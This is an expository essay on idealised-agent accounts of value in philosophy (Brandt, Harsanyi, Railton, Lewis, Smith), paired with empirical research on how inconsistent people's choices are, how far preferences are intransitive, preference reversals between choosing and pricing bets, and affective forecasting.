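# Human incoherence and the ideal self in accounts of value

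## What do idealised-agent accounts of value assume about people?

An idealised-agent account holds that what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do, depends on what that person would want under improved conditions, usually more knowledge, better reasoning and more reflection. The ideal self is the person as they would be under those conditions. The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, John Rawls, Richard Hare and Peter Railton among those who have since developed or endorsed it.

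These theories respond to a weakness in the simpler theory that whatever a person wants is good for that person. Bernard Williams gave the standard illustration in *Internal and External Reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the glass in front of him contains gin, so he wants to drink from it, but it contains petrol. He would not want to drink it if he knew, and Williams concludes that he has no reason to. He would still want a gin and tonic, and Tubert (2016) points out in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that this desire could give him grounds to go to the shop and buy some gin.

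Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things that would benefit them and lead them to want things that would not. Sobel imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. He also describes a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable.

In each of these cases, the correction seems to come from the person's own wants, once the person knows the facts. This appeals to subjectivists, who hold that a person's desires make things good for that person, rather than responding to goodness that was already there. Philosophers dispute whether subjectivists are entitled to replace actual desires with improved ones, and David Enoch has argued that they are not.

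### Five versions of the ideal self

Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires by exposing them to facts. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly calls to mind the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", although he left out most of what therapists do. He ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced relaxation, because each could introduce someone else's values. A desire is rational if it would survive the procedure or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt then proposed that philosophers could replace "good" with "rationally desired" without losing anything worth keeping.

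Some people learn a desire so firmly in early life that no amount of information can shift it. Brandt accepted the odd consequence that such a desire is rational by his definition. Sennett objects that the craving of an alcoholic who has already lost his family, his job and his friends would then count as rational. Even if Brandt was only stipulating a use for the word "rational", he wanted "rationally desired" to replace "good", and it is hard to believe that the next drink is good for this man merely because information can't shift his craving. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen.

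In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished between manifest and true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are those shown in his behaviour, including those that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong passing emotion. His true preferences are those he would have if he knew every relevant fact, always reasoned carefully, and were in the frame of mind that most favours rational choice. Harsanyi combined this distinction with a principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants. On his view, someone who calls a man's desire bad for him is claiming that it conflicts with the man's own preferences at some deeper level.

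Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A would cure him, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi treats addiction differently from Brandt. If a drug user concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, his informed preference is to quit, even if he gives in whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi also excludes preferences he calls spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing yet again, or a fashionable taste that someone has talked himself into. These exclusions are sensible, but they require somebody to decide which of a person's preferences are the real ones, and information alone will not settle that.

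Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes an actual person, A, and an idealised counterpart, A+, who has unqualified powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, and no defect in choosing means to ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even knowing how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. For Railton, the facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances make the fluids good for him, not the wish of Lonnie-Plus, and those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would have the wish.

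David Lewis's theory is less demanding. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999) summarises it as the view that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains the terms. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person fully imagines what the thing would be like. "We" may refer to everyone who shares the disposition or, in the limiting case, only to the speaker.

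Michael Smith's ideal self is the most demanding of the five. Smith holds that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. A fully rational self has the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a maximally coherent set of desires. Smith thinks of deliberation as a search for a set of desires that is coherent and justified as a whole. Suppose someone wants to help one neighbour, a cousin and two colleagues, but has no general wish to help people in trouble. The rational self may acquire the general wish because it would unify the separate ones and give them a rationale. It may also drop a desire that fits with nothing else. Smith also claims that ordinary talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, whatever they wanted at the start.

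### A person's good, a person's reasons, and morality

The five accounts are about different things. Brandt meant his for ethics generally, while Harsanyi's true preferences and Railton's objective interests mainly concern what is good for one individual. Williams's and Smith's accounts are about reasons for action. Sobel notes that a theory of reasons can count all of the ideal self's desires, but a theory of a person's good has to say which of them bear on that person's own benefit, because people can knowingly sacrifice themselves for others. Nobody has found an easy way to do this.

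Railton concedes that, because of how some people are made, their non-moral good may include things others find repulsive. He would rather call such things morally bad than pretend they could not benefit anyone. Lewis's theory covers value in general, while Smith (1989), in the same symposium, offered a theory of moral rightness. Smith thought the two theories did not compete, since a theory of rightness would draw on a theory of value.

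Harsanyi goes furthest in building morality out of individual preferences. He proves that if each person's preferences meet certain standards of rationality, if the moral judge's preferences meet the same standards, and if the judge sides with any preference that somebody holds and nobody opposes, then the judge must rank societies by a weighted sum:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, with every weight a greater than zero.

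Each U is one individual's utility function, which represents that person's preferences as numbers. Treating everyone equally means giving each function the same weight. Harsanyi wants the utilities to reflect true preferences, but he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when they are true preferences by his own definition. So the ideal self's preferences fully determine what is good for a person, but only partly determine what others owe that person.

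### An adviser or a model to copy

A person could use an ideal self as a guide either by doing what the ideal self would do or by doing what the ideal self would want them to do. The first approach, copying, goes wrong in simple cases. crazy88 and a co-author, on the web forum LessWrong, mention a person who wants to see a film and needs to look up the session times. A fully informed version of that person already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, but the actual person has reason to. Improving the person removes the needs that the theory was supposed to explain, a problem philosophers call the conditional fallacy.

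Copying what a perfectly rational person would do can also be dangerous. Tubert retells a case that Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent's face with her racquet. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual player walks over, she will not be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. A rational adviser who knew this would want her to leave the court and calm down.

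Railton includes the adviser in his definition for a similar reason. A+, the idealised version of A, presumably wants no more information for himself because he already has all of it, but he might well want A to seek some.

Johnson (1997) criticises the adviser theory in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*. He argues that a theory in which people copy their ideal selves can accommodate Smith's cases, and that an advice theory loses the connection between having a reason and being able to act on it, which was the point of starting from a person's motivations. Tubert replies that the connection survives because good advice depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology. For people who make mistakes, the adviser seems the better device, because only the adviser takes the mistakes into account.

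But it also requires the adviser to decide which of a person's features to treat as fixed circumstances, such as the squash player's temper, and which to treat as errors, such as the belief that the glass holds gin. Tubert proposes sorting desires by whether they depend on other desires. A wish to take the number 5 bus depends on a wish to go to the beach and a belief about where the bus goes, so it no longer counts if the belief is false. A plain craving for pickles doesn't depend on anything else, so the adviser has to accept it and work around it.

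### Information, consistency and reflectiveness

The improvements fall into three groups. All five philosophers require information, but they differ over how much and what kind. Brandt requires relevant facts, vividly present, Lewis requires imaginative acquaintance, and Railton requires complete information. Norlin (1995) reviews Connie Rosati's attack on the idea that such an all-knowing adviser could exist, and suggests a more modest standard on which people need only know as much as they are capable of knowing.

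Reflectiveness means attending to the information, thinking about it carefully, and standing back from a mood or craving. Someone can know every fact about a drug without reflecting on any of them. Reflectiveness is why Harsanyi asks for a favourable state of mind as well as the facts, and why Lewis looks at desires about desires.

Consistency concerns coherence, which is the fit among a person's preferences, beliefs and intentions, whatever they are about. So a coherent person may have strange or even horrible tastes. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given its preferences and beliefs, express coherence as axioms, which are formal conditions on preferences. Three of these axioms matter most here.

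- **Transitivity.** Whoever prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble leaves the preference between them unchanged. Someone who prefers an opera ticket to a football ticket should also prefer a coin toss that pays the opera ticket on heads to one that pays the football ticket on heads, if both tosses pay the same thing on tails.
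- **Dominance.** A person prefers a gamble that offers a better chance of reaching every prize level. (A tie at some levels is allowed.) Compare a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise 20 with a 40% chance of 100 and otherwise 10. The first gamble is more likely to pay at least 100 and more likely to pay at least 20, and both are certain to pay at least 10, so the first should win.

Axioms of this type allow an economist to give someone a utility function. Harsanyi requires a person's preferences to rank every pair of options and to satisfy transitivity, continuity (roughly, no sudden jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly) and the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. He adds that preferences between lotteries should depend only on the possible prizes and the random events that decide among them. If someone's preferences meet these conditions, an economist can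 assign each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. Harsanyi complains that most philosophers don't realise how weak these postulates are. They may well be weak as demands on an ideal self, but his theorem applies only to people whose personal preferences satisfy them.

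### Three jobs

A person has three job offers:

| Job | Yearly pay | Commute each way |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 20 minutes |
| B | 52,000 | 35 minutes |
| C | 54,000 | 50 minutes |

If the pay of two jobs differs by less than 3,000, the person chooses the one with the shorter commute. Otherwise, the person chooses the one with the higher pay. This rule makes some sense, since a small difference in salary may hardly be noticeable over a year, while an extra quarter of an hour on the train is noticeable every morning. The pay of A and B differs by 2,000, as does the pay of B and C, so the person goes by commute and prefers A to B and B to C. The pay of A and C differs by 4,000, so the person goes by pay and prefers C to A. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign a higher number to A than to B,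 to B than to C, and to C than to A.

Suppose the person knows the pay and the travel times exactly, has tried each commute for a month, and cares about nothing else in the choice. Unlike in the case of the glass of petrol, there is no false belief to correct, yet it is unclear which job is best for this person.

Brandt's procedure could include pointing out the circle, since he allows logic as well as facts. If the person still keeps all three preferences, they have survived the procedure and are rational by his definition. On Lewis's account, good pay and a short commute may both turn out to be values. But Nolan notes that Lewis declined to say how values balance against each other, so the account doesn't settle which job to choose. Railton speaks of A+'s views as generating a ranking of A's interests. He allows for ties, in which several sets of wants appeal equally to A+, but a circle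 is not a tie, because whichever job the person takes, they prefer another. Harsanyi would have to hope that careful reasoning breaks the circle, because a person with circular preferences has no utility function to add to his sum.

Only Smith's account rules out the circle by definition, given that transitivity is part of coherence. A maximally coherent self would have to give up at least one of the three preferences. Reversing the preference for C over A gives the ranking A, B, C. Reversing A over B gives B, C, A, and reversing B over C gives C, A, B. Each reversal changes only one preference and produces a transitive ranking, but each puts a different job first.

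## How inconsistent are people's choices?

The person with three job offers is imaginary, but economists can look for the same fault in real people by studying what they buy at known prices, which is evidence of what they prefer. The results can't be summarized in a single number. Someone who contradicts themselves often may lose only pennies, while a rare contradiction can be expensive, and either kind may come from circular preferences or a simple mistake.

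### A test based on purchases

Suppose a person spends 10 on apples and pears in each of two weeks.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 | 8 |

In week 1, the person could have bought the week 2 basket and had 2 left over. They bought four apples and two pears instead, so presumably they prefer that basket. In week 2, they could have bought the four apples and two pears, again with 2 left over, but they chose the other basket. If the person prefers more to less and their tastes stayed the same, no utility function fits both purchases.

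The general rule is called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over any basket that would have cost the same or less. These preferences can form a chain, such as x over y and y over z. GARP requires that the person then never buys z when x would have cost strictly less. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases obeys GARP if and only if some utility function, on which more is better, could have produced them. So GARP tests whether purchases fit some complete and transitive ranking. Someone who follows a crude rule of thumb can pass without maximising anything.

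Afriat also proposed a measure of how inconsistent someone's choices are, usually called the efficiency index. It counts a purchase as evidence of preference only if the other basket costs no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. In the fruit example, the person spent 10 each time and the alternative cost 8. If e is above 0.8, 10e is more than 8 and the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 the two amounts are equal, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. The index is the highest e that leaves no contradictions, which here is 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and this person's shortfall of 0.2 is roughly the share of the budget they waste.

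Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead calculate how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency. The trader buys the apple-heavy basket for 8 at week 2 prices and sells it to the person for 10 at week 1 prices. The trader also buys the pear-heavy basket for 8 at week 1 prices and sells it to the person for 10 at week 2 prices. The profit is 2 + 2 = 4. The person spends 20 in total, so the money pump index is 4/20, or 20%. The trader is hypothetical, a way to measure the inconsistency in money. Whether being open to such a trader is a reason to be coherent is a separate question.

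The two indices agree about the fruit, but they can differ greatly. Echenique and colleagues construct a loop of three purchases in which a person might, for example, spend 10, 10 and 100 when the next basket in the loop would have cost 10, 10 and 1. The money pump index is 99/120, or 82.5%. The efficiency index is 1, because the slightest reduction in e breaks the loop at the ties, regardless of the 99 wasted on the third purchase. A high efficiency score is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, at least when the loops are long.

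### Portfolios and groceries

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known measurement from a general population. The study recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times. The prices of the accounts changed from round to round, and only one account paid out, with each equally likely to be the one that did. At the end, the computer picked one round and the participant received the money from it.

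The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 on an earlier version of the task, even though it had 50 rounds, which gave them more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger people, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes.

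These scores miss some inconsistent choices. A participant who puts everything into the first account every time gets a perfect 1, even in rounds where the first account is more expensive. In those rounds the choice violates dominance, because the accounts are equally likely to pay and the participant could switch to the cheaper one for the same chance of a bigger prize. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added to each person's 25 decisions their mirror images, with the prices and the holdings swapped. If someone buys 4 units of the first account and 2 of the second at prices of 2 and 1, the mirror image is buying 2 and 4 at prices of 1 and 2, and the two choices contradict each other as in the fruit example. Testing for dominance as well as transitivity in this way lowered the average score to 0.733, which more than doubled the shortfall from a perfect score, from 12% to 27%.

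These mistakes may also matter outside the experiment. Among the households studied, an increase of one standard deviation in the score of the person who handled the finances was associated with 15–19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. Choi and colleagues conclude that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions. That is a natural interpretation, but a correlation in a single sample of about 500 households is weak evidence on its own.

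Echenique and colleagues used supermarket records to study two years of everyday food purchases by 494 households in a Midwestern American city. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once, but violations were rare within each household, with a median of two among the 325 possible pairs of periods. The violations were also small, with an average money pump index of about 6%, or $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213.

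Even that may overstate the problem. The researchers knew the shelf price but not always what shoppers paid, because some used coupons. When they tested whether errors of this size could account for the violations, they could not rule it out for any of them. The test is biased towards finding households consistent, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of its original size before they could reject this explanation in even 5% of cases. The households may still have been inconsistent, but these data can't establish that they were.

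A count of violations is also hard to interpret unless we know how easy it was to commit one. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that spent at random on the same budgets as real households, and on average only three or four out of 494 violated GARP. Real households violated it a hundred times as often. The researchers conclude that random spending is a poor benchmark, since random behaviour can look very much like rational behaviour.

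### The same people in two settings

If consistency is a general ability, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had 24 months of records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases. The same customers then made 22 decisions in an experiment much like the Dutch one.

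| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Average index for simulated random choices | 0.635 | 0.847 |
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| People whose choices a random chooser would be unlikely to match | 77% | 23% |

Average scores in the experiment and the supermarket were almost identical, but the rank correlation between people's two scores was −0.011. How consistent someone was in the experiment did not predict how consistent they were in the supermarket. Three other measures of inconsistency, including the money pump index, gave the same result.

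The supermarket scores may be mostly noise, but that can't be the whole explanation. As the table shows, random spending scores 0.847 there, so 0.946 is less impressive than 0.941 in the experiment. Supermarket scores from different years were also only weakly correlated, at 0.11 to 0.19. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, the correlations between scores for decisions about risk, sharing and food ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. If a single trait lay behind all the scores, correlations of about 0.15 within the supermarket and 0.3 within the experiment would imply a correlation of about 0.2 between the two settings (the square root of 0.15 × 0.3). With over a thousand people, Chen and colleagues would have easily detected that.

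The two scores also correlate with different things. People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket. People who did better on a reasoning test were better at respecting dominance in the experiment, but no more consistent in the supermarket. Practice helped within the experiment, where the average index rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second. So the wealth finding from the Netherlands may be sound, but it is hard to read as evidence of a single ability that people bring to every choice. For idealised-agent accounts, this means the distance between a person and a coherent version of that person depends on which choices one examines.

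Some of the apparent inconsistency may reflect changes in taste. GARP assumes that preferences stay the same, so a person who wants more vegetables in spring may fail it without being confused. Chen and colleagues found that spring purchases were less consistent with autumn or winter purchases than randomly split groups of the same purchases were with each other. Echenique and colleagues looked for a similar seasonal effect with ice cream and found none.

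### Circular preferences or noise?

Shopping records rarely contain exactly the same choice twice, so they can't show how much a person varies when nothing has changed. Psychologists deal with this by repeating the question. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, ran the classic experiment, which he designed to produce circular preferences. He used five gambles. These are their equivalents in 2007 dollars:

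| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |

Tversky thought that some people would choose among these gambles as the job-seeker chose among jobs. The chances of winning for neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24, so these people would ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. They would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But they would prefer e to a, because the difference in chances between those two is too large to ignore.

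Tversky picked eight people from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular choices, and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times. They did not always choose the same gamble from a pair, so he counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. By this standard, some of the eight had circular preferences. Hundreds of later publications cited the result.

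Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that the standard is wrong. They describe a student whose adviser always picks the closer of two meeting places. She teaches next to the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, the business library (B) on Wednesdays and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays. Ranked by distance, the places come out as follows:

- Monday: A, B, C
- Wednesday: B, C, A
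- Friday: C, A, B

Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking is transitive every day.

They propose a different test. On any one occasion, score each preference 1 if the person has it and 0 if not. If the person's ranking is transitive, the scores for x over y and y over z, minus the score for x over z, can never come to more than 1. What is true on every occasion is true on average, so the proportions of choices must satisfy

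P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This is called the triangle inequality. The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose a second adviser picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. This adviser fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. Yet the second adviser passes Tversky's test and looks more sensible.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to Tversky's eight participants, and only one failed by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices. Again, one student failed significantly, on both sets of cash gambles. The researchers concluded that they had little evidence of circular preferences in anyone.

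In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agrees that Tversky's evidence is weak but shows that the new test can miss circular preferences completely. For example, two people might each choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C once in each of 100 blocks of questions.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks ranked A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Blocks ranked C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
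| Blocks ranked B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Circular blocks: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Circular blocks in the opposite direction | 0 | 34 |
| Total choices of A over B | 66 | 66 |
| Total choices of B over C | 67 | 66 |
| Total choices of C over A | 67 | 66 |

The first person's choices are transitive in every block, and the second person's are transitive in none. But their totals are almost the same, and both sets of totals satisfy the triangle inequality. Only the totals survive from Tversky's data, and no test that uses only totals could distinguish these two people.

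The triangle inequality test can also be wrong in the other direction. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of a person who always ranks x above y and y above z but sometimes chooses by mistake. If the person errs 5% of the time between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z, the sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, so the person fails the test despite having no circular preferences. Depending on the kind of noise in people's choices, choice frequencies can therefore hide real circular preferences or suggest ones that don't exist.

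To address this, Birnbaum keeps the choices from each block together and asks each question twice within a block. If a person has a fixed preference within the block and errs on each answer with probability e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). So if the answers differ 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Researchers can then use the error rates to estimate how many people have each true pattern of preferences. In an earlier study of 327 people, who chose among gambles like Tversky's but with prizes a hundred times larger, Birnbaum and a co-author estimated that only 1% had truly circular preferences on a set of three gambles.

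He also looked again at Regenwetter's 18 students. For 15 of them, blocks close together in time resembled each other more than blocks further apart, which suggests their preferences drifted during the experiment. One student who had passed the triangle test preferred C to B, D to C and E to D, but B to E, in 12 of 20 repetitions. That looks like a real circle, though with five gambles one could have appeared by chance in several places.

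### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to settle the dispute by also looking at how long people take to answer. Decades of experiments show that people answer easy questions faster than hard ones and make fewer mistakes on them. A choice that goes against someone's real preference should therefore tend to be slow, because it is most likely when the person values the options almost equally.

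Their criterion works as follows. Take any deadline t, and look only at the occasions when the person chose between x and y within that time. If x is ahead of y for some deadlines but not for others, the test is inconclusive. If x is at least level with y for every deadline, and ahead for some, then the person truly prefers x. In symbols, the condition is

P(x over y) × F(x, t) ≥ P(y over x) × F(y, t) for every t,

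where F(x, t) is the share of the person's choices of x that took no longer than t. The proof requires that the noise averages out to zero and that stronger preferences produce faster choices, but it doesn't require the noise to have any particular shape.

Two participants from an earlier brain-scanning experiment show why it helps to check whether a majority choice holds at every deadline. Both had circular majority choices over three gambles. The first had majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the 60% majority did not hold at every deadline, so noise could explain the circle. The second had majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, and all three held. This person preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance to a 35% chance of $450, but preferred the 35% chance to the 41% chance.

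The authors applied the method to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. They examined every loop of gambles for which they could establish all of a person's preferences. On average, the preferences were circular in 19.24% of these loops in one experiment and 13.83% in the other. The most common circles arose when people accepted a series of small trade-offs but rejected them combined, much as the job-seeker did.

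These percentages are not shares of people, and they may exaggerate how much is wrong with anyone's preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a single odd preference can create many circles. If someone ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 with larger numbers first, but puts 0 above 101, that one exception produces 100 circles of three. But the method established complete loops for only about a fifth of cases in the larger experiment and half in the smaller one, so it may have missed some circles.

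The result also depends heavily on the link between speed and strength of preference. Suppose the adviser who picks the nearest meeting place takes exactly three seconds over every choice. At any deadline of three seconds or more, she still picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so her preferences would count as truly circular, although they never are. Experiments give good reason to think that most people are not like her, but the claim that no transitive preferences could explain the data holds only if people choose faster when their preferences are stronger.

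Some people probably do have circular preferences, mainly when one option is slightly better in one respect and slightly worse in another. But even when researchers chose gambles of this kind to encourage circular preferences, most people's choices fit a transitive ranking with some noise.

### Choosing and pricing

People can also contradict themselves by answering what appears to be the same question in two ways. Consider two bets:

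- The P bet has an 80% chance of paying $5.
- The $ bet has a 20% chance of paying $20.

Suppose one bet offers a high chance of a small win, another offers a low chance of a large win, and each is worth $4 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bets and choices in gambling decisions*, found that many people who choose a bet of the first kind put a higher price on one of the second kind. Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downwards for the chance of losing, usually not far enough. Choosing between bets offers no such natural starting point.

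Braga (2003) notes in *Preference Reversal* that these reversals seem to imply either intransitive preferences or a failure of procedure invariance, the assumption that different ways of eliciting a preference give the same answer. Suppose someone chooses the P bet but prices it at $4 and the $ bet at $6. If the prices are accurate, the person is indifferent between the $ bet and $6, prefers $6 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and the P bet. They should therefore prefer the $ bet, but they chose the P bet, so their preferences form a circle. If the prices are inaccurate, the preferences may be transitive and the fault lies in the pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals in this second way.

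Noise can also produce a lopsided pattern of reversals, simply because people find pricing harder than choosing. Suppose four in five people truly prefer the P bet, and errors in choosing and pricing are independent. If both methods get a person's preference wrong 20% of the time, 16% of people will choose the P bet and price the $ bet higher, and another 16% will do the opposite. If choosing goes wrong only 10% of the time and pricing 30%, the figures become 23% and 11%. But as long as most people truly prefer the P bet and each method is right more often than not, independent errors can't make most of the people who choose the P bet price the $ bet higher.

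But pricing errors needn't be equally likely in both directions. A sensible price lies between zero and the prize, which leaves much more room to overprice the $ bet. If a person had no idea what either bet was worth and named a random price in that range for each, the average would be $2.50 for the P bet and $10 for the $ bet, and the $ bet would get the higher price seven times out of eight. Guessing would then produce the same pattern as starting from the prize and adjusting too little, so we can't tell from the direction of the reversals alone which of the two caused them.

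## How far do people fall short in information and reflection?

The people who chose and priced bets in these experiments knew every prize and probability. Someone deciding whether to marry or change careers knows much less and has to guess how the result would feel. Most idealised-agent accounts require the ideal agent to know these things, and Railton's A+ would even know how A would react to success or failure.

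### Predicting feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. They test these forecasts by comparing what people expect to feel with what they, or others in the same position, later report. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) first surveyed 532 students on a psychology course in Texas, who rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through a break-up averaged 5.27, and predicted that their happiness would average 3.89 two months after one. But the 36 students who had been through a break-up within the past two months averaged 5.42. Predictions about a good event were much more accurate. Single students predicted an average of 5.79 after six months in a relationship, and students in relationships averaged between 5.7 and 5.9.

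The researchers then asked 33 assistant professors how happy they expected to be in each of the ten years after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. They compared these predictions with the happiness of 67 people who had already been through the tenure decision at the same university.

| | Predicted happiness | Actual happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5, tenure granted | 5.90 | 5.24 |
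| Years 1–5, tenure denied | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years 6–10, tenure granted | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Years 6–10, tenure denied | 4.97 | 5.23 |

For the first five years, the assistant professors expected a gap of about 2.5 points between success and failure. The actual gap was about 0.5, which could easily be chance. But the average of 4.71 comes from only seven people, so the true gap could be much larger.

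Both comparisons are also between different people. Students who have never had a break-up may be the ones who would take it worst, and the professors who would mind most about losing tenure may work hardest to get it. To avoid this problem, Gilbert and colleagues questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, had rated their happiness at 5.00 on election day and predicted it would be 4.07 a month after a defeat, but it was 5.33. Their opinion of Bush had also improved, from 2.93 to 3.60 on a seven-point scale, although they had predicted no change and he had not yet taken office.

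Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call the psychological immune system. People talk themselves out of disappointment, for example by deciding that they never really loved the person who left them. This works best when they don't notice they're doing it, so they fail to allow for it in their predictions. Another cause is focalism, which means concentrating on one event and forgetting what else will be happening at the time.

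These mistakes concern information. An assistant professor may dread being turned down because she expects years of misery. Her belief about the future is false, much as Williams's gin drinker has a false belief about what is in his glass. She may have wanted a contented life all along, and correcting the belief would not change that wish. The Richards supporters are a harder case because their opinion of Bush changed as well as their mood. Even if they had known in advance that they would come to like him better, they would still have had to decide whether their earlier or later opinion was the better guide.

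### A question that people misread

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to be about the event. If so, people predict how they will feel about the event but later report how they feel in general, and the two answers will differ even if their forecasts are perfect.

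Before the 2008 presidential election, the researchers asked 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain to predict how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 9, just after an Obama victory. Half predicted their happiness in general, and half their happiness about the result. The wording made almost no difference. McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 for general happiness and 3.06 for happiness about the result.

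The apparent accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on the wording of the later question. When the researchers asked McCain's supporters how happy they were in general, they reported being 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted. When asked about Obama's election, they were about as unhappy as they had expected to be. Across both camps, the correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.30 for the general question and 0.89 for the specific one. The second figure is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it looks, because anyone could guess that Obama's supporters would be happier about his election than McCain's supporters would be, and that difference alone would produce a high correlation.

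Levine and colleagues also asked 99 students how they had understood the general question. Three-quarters said they had taken it to mean how happy they would be when the election result came to mind.

If this misreading were the whole explanation, clearing it up would remove the error. The researchers tested this with 181 students who were about to take an exam. Some answered only the general question. Others first answered two extra questions, about how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it obvious that the general question was about something else. Among students who did worse than they expected, those asked only the general question had predicted a happiness of 4.42 and later reported 6.36. Those asked the extra questions had predicted 5.40 and later reported 6.03. Clarifying the question removed about two-thirds of the error.

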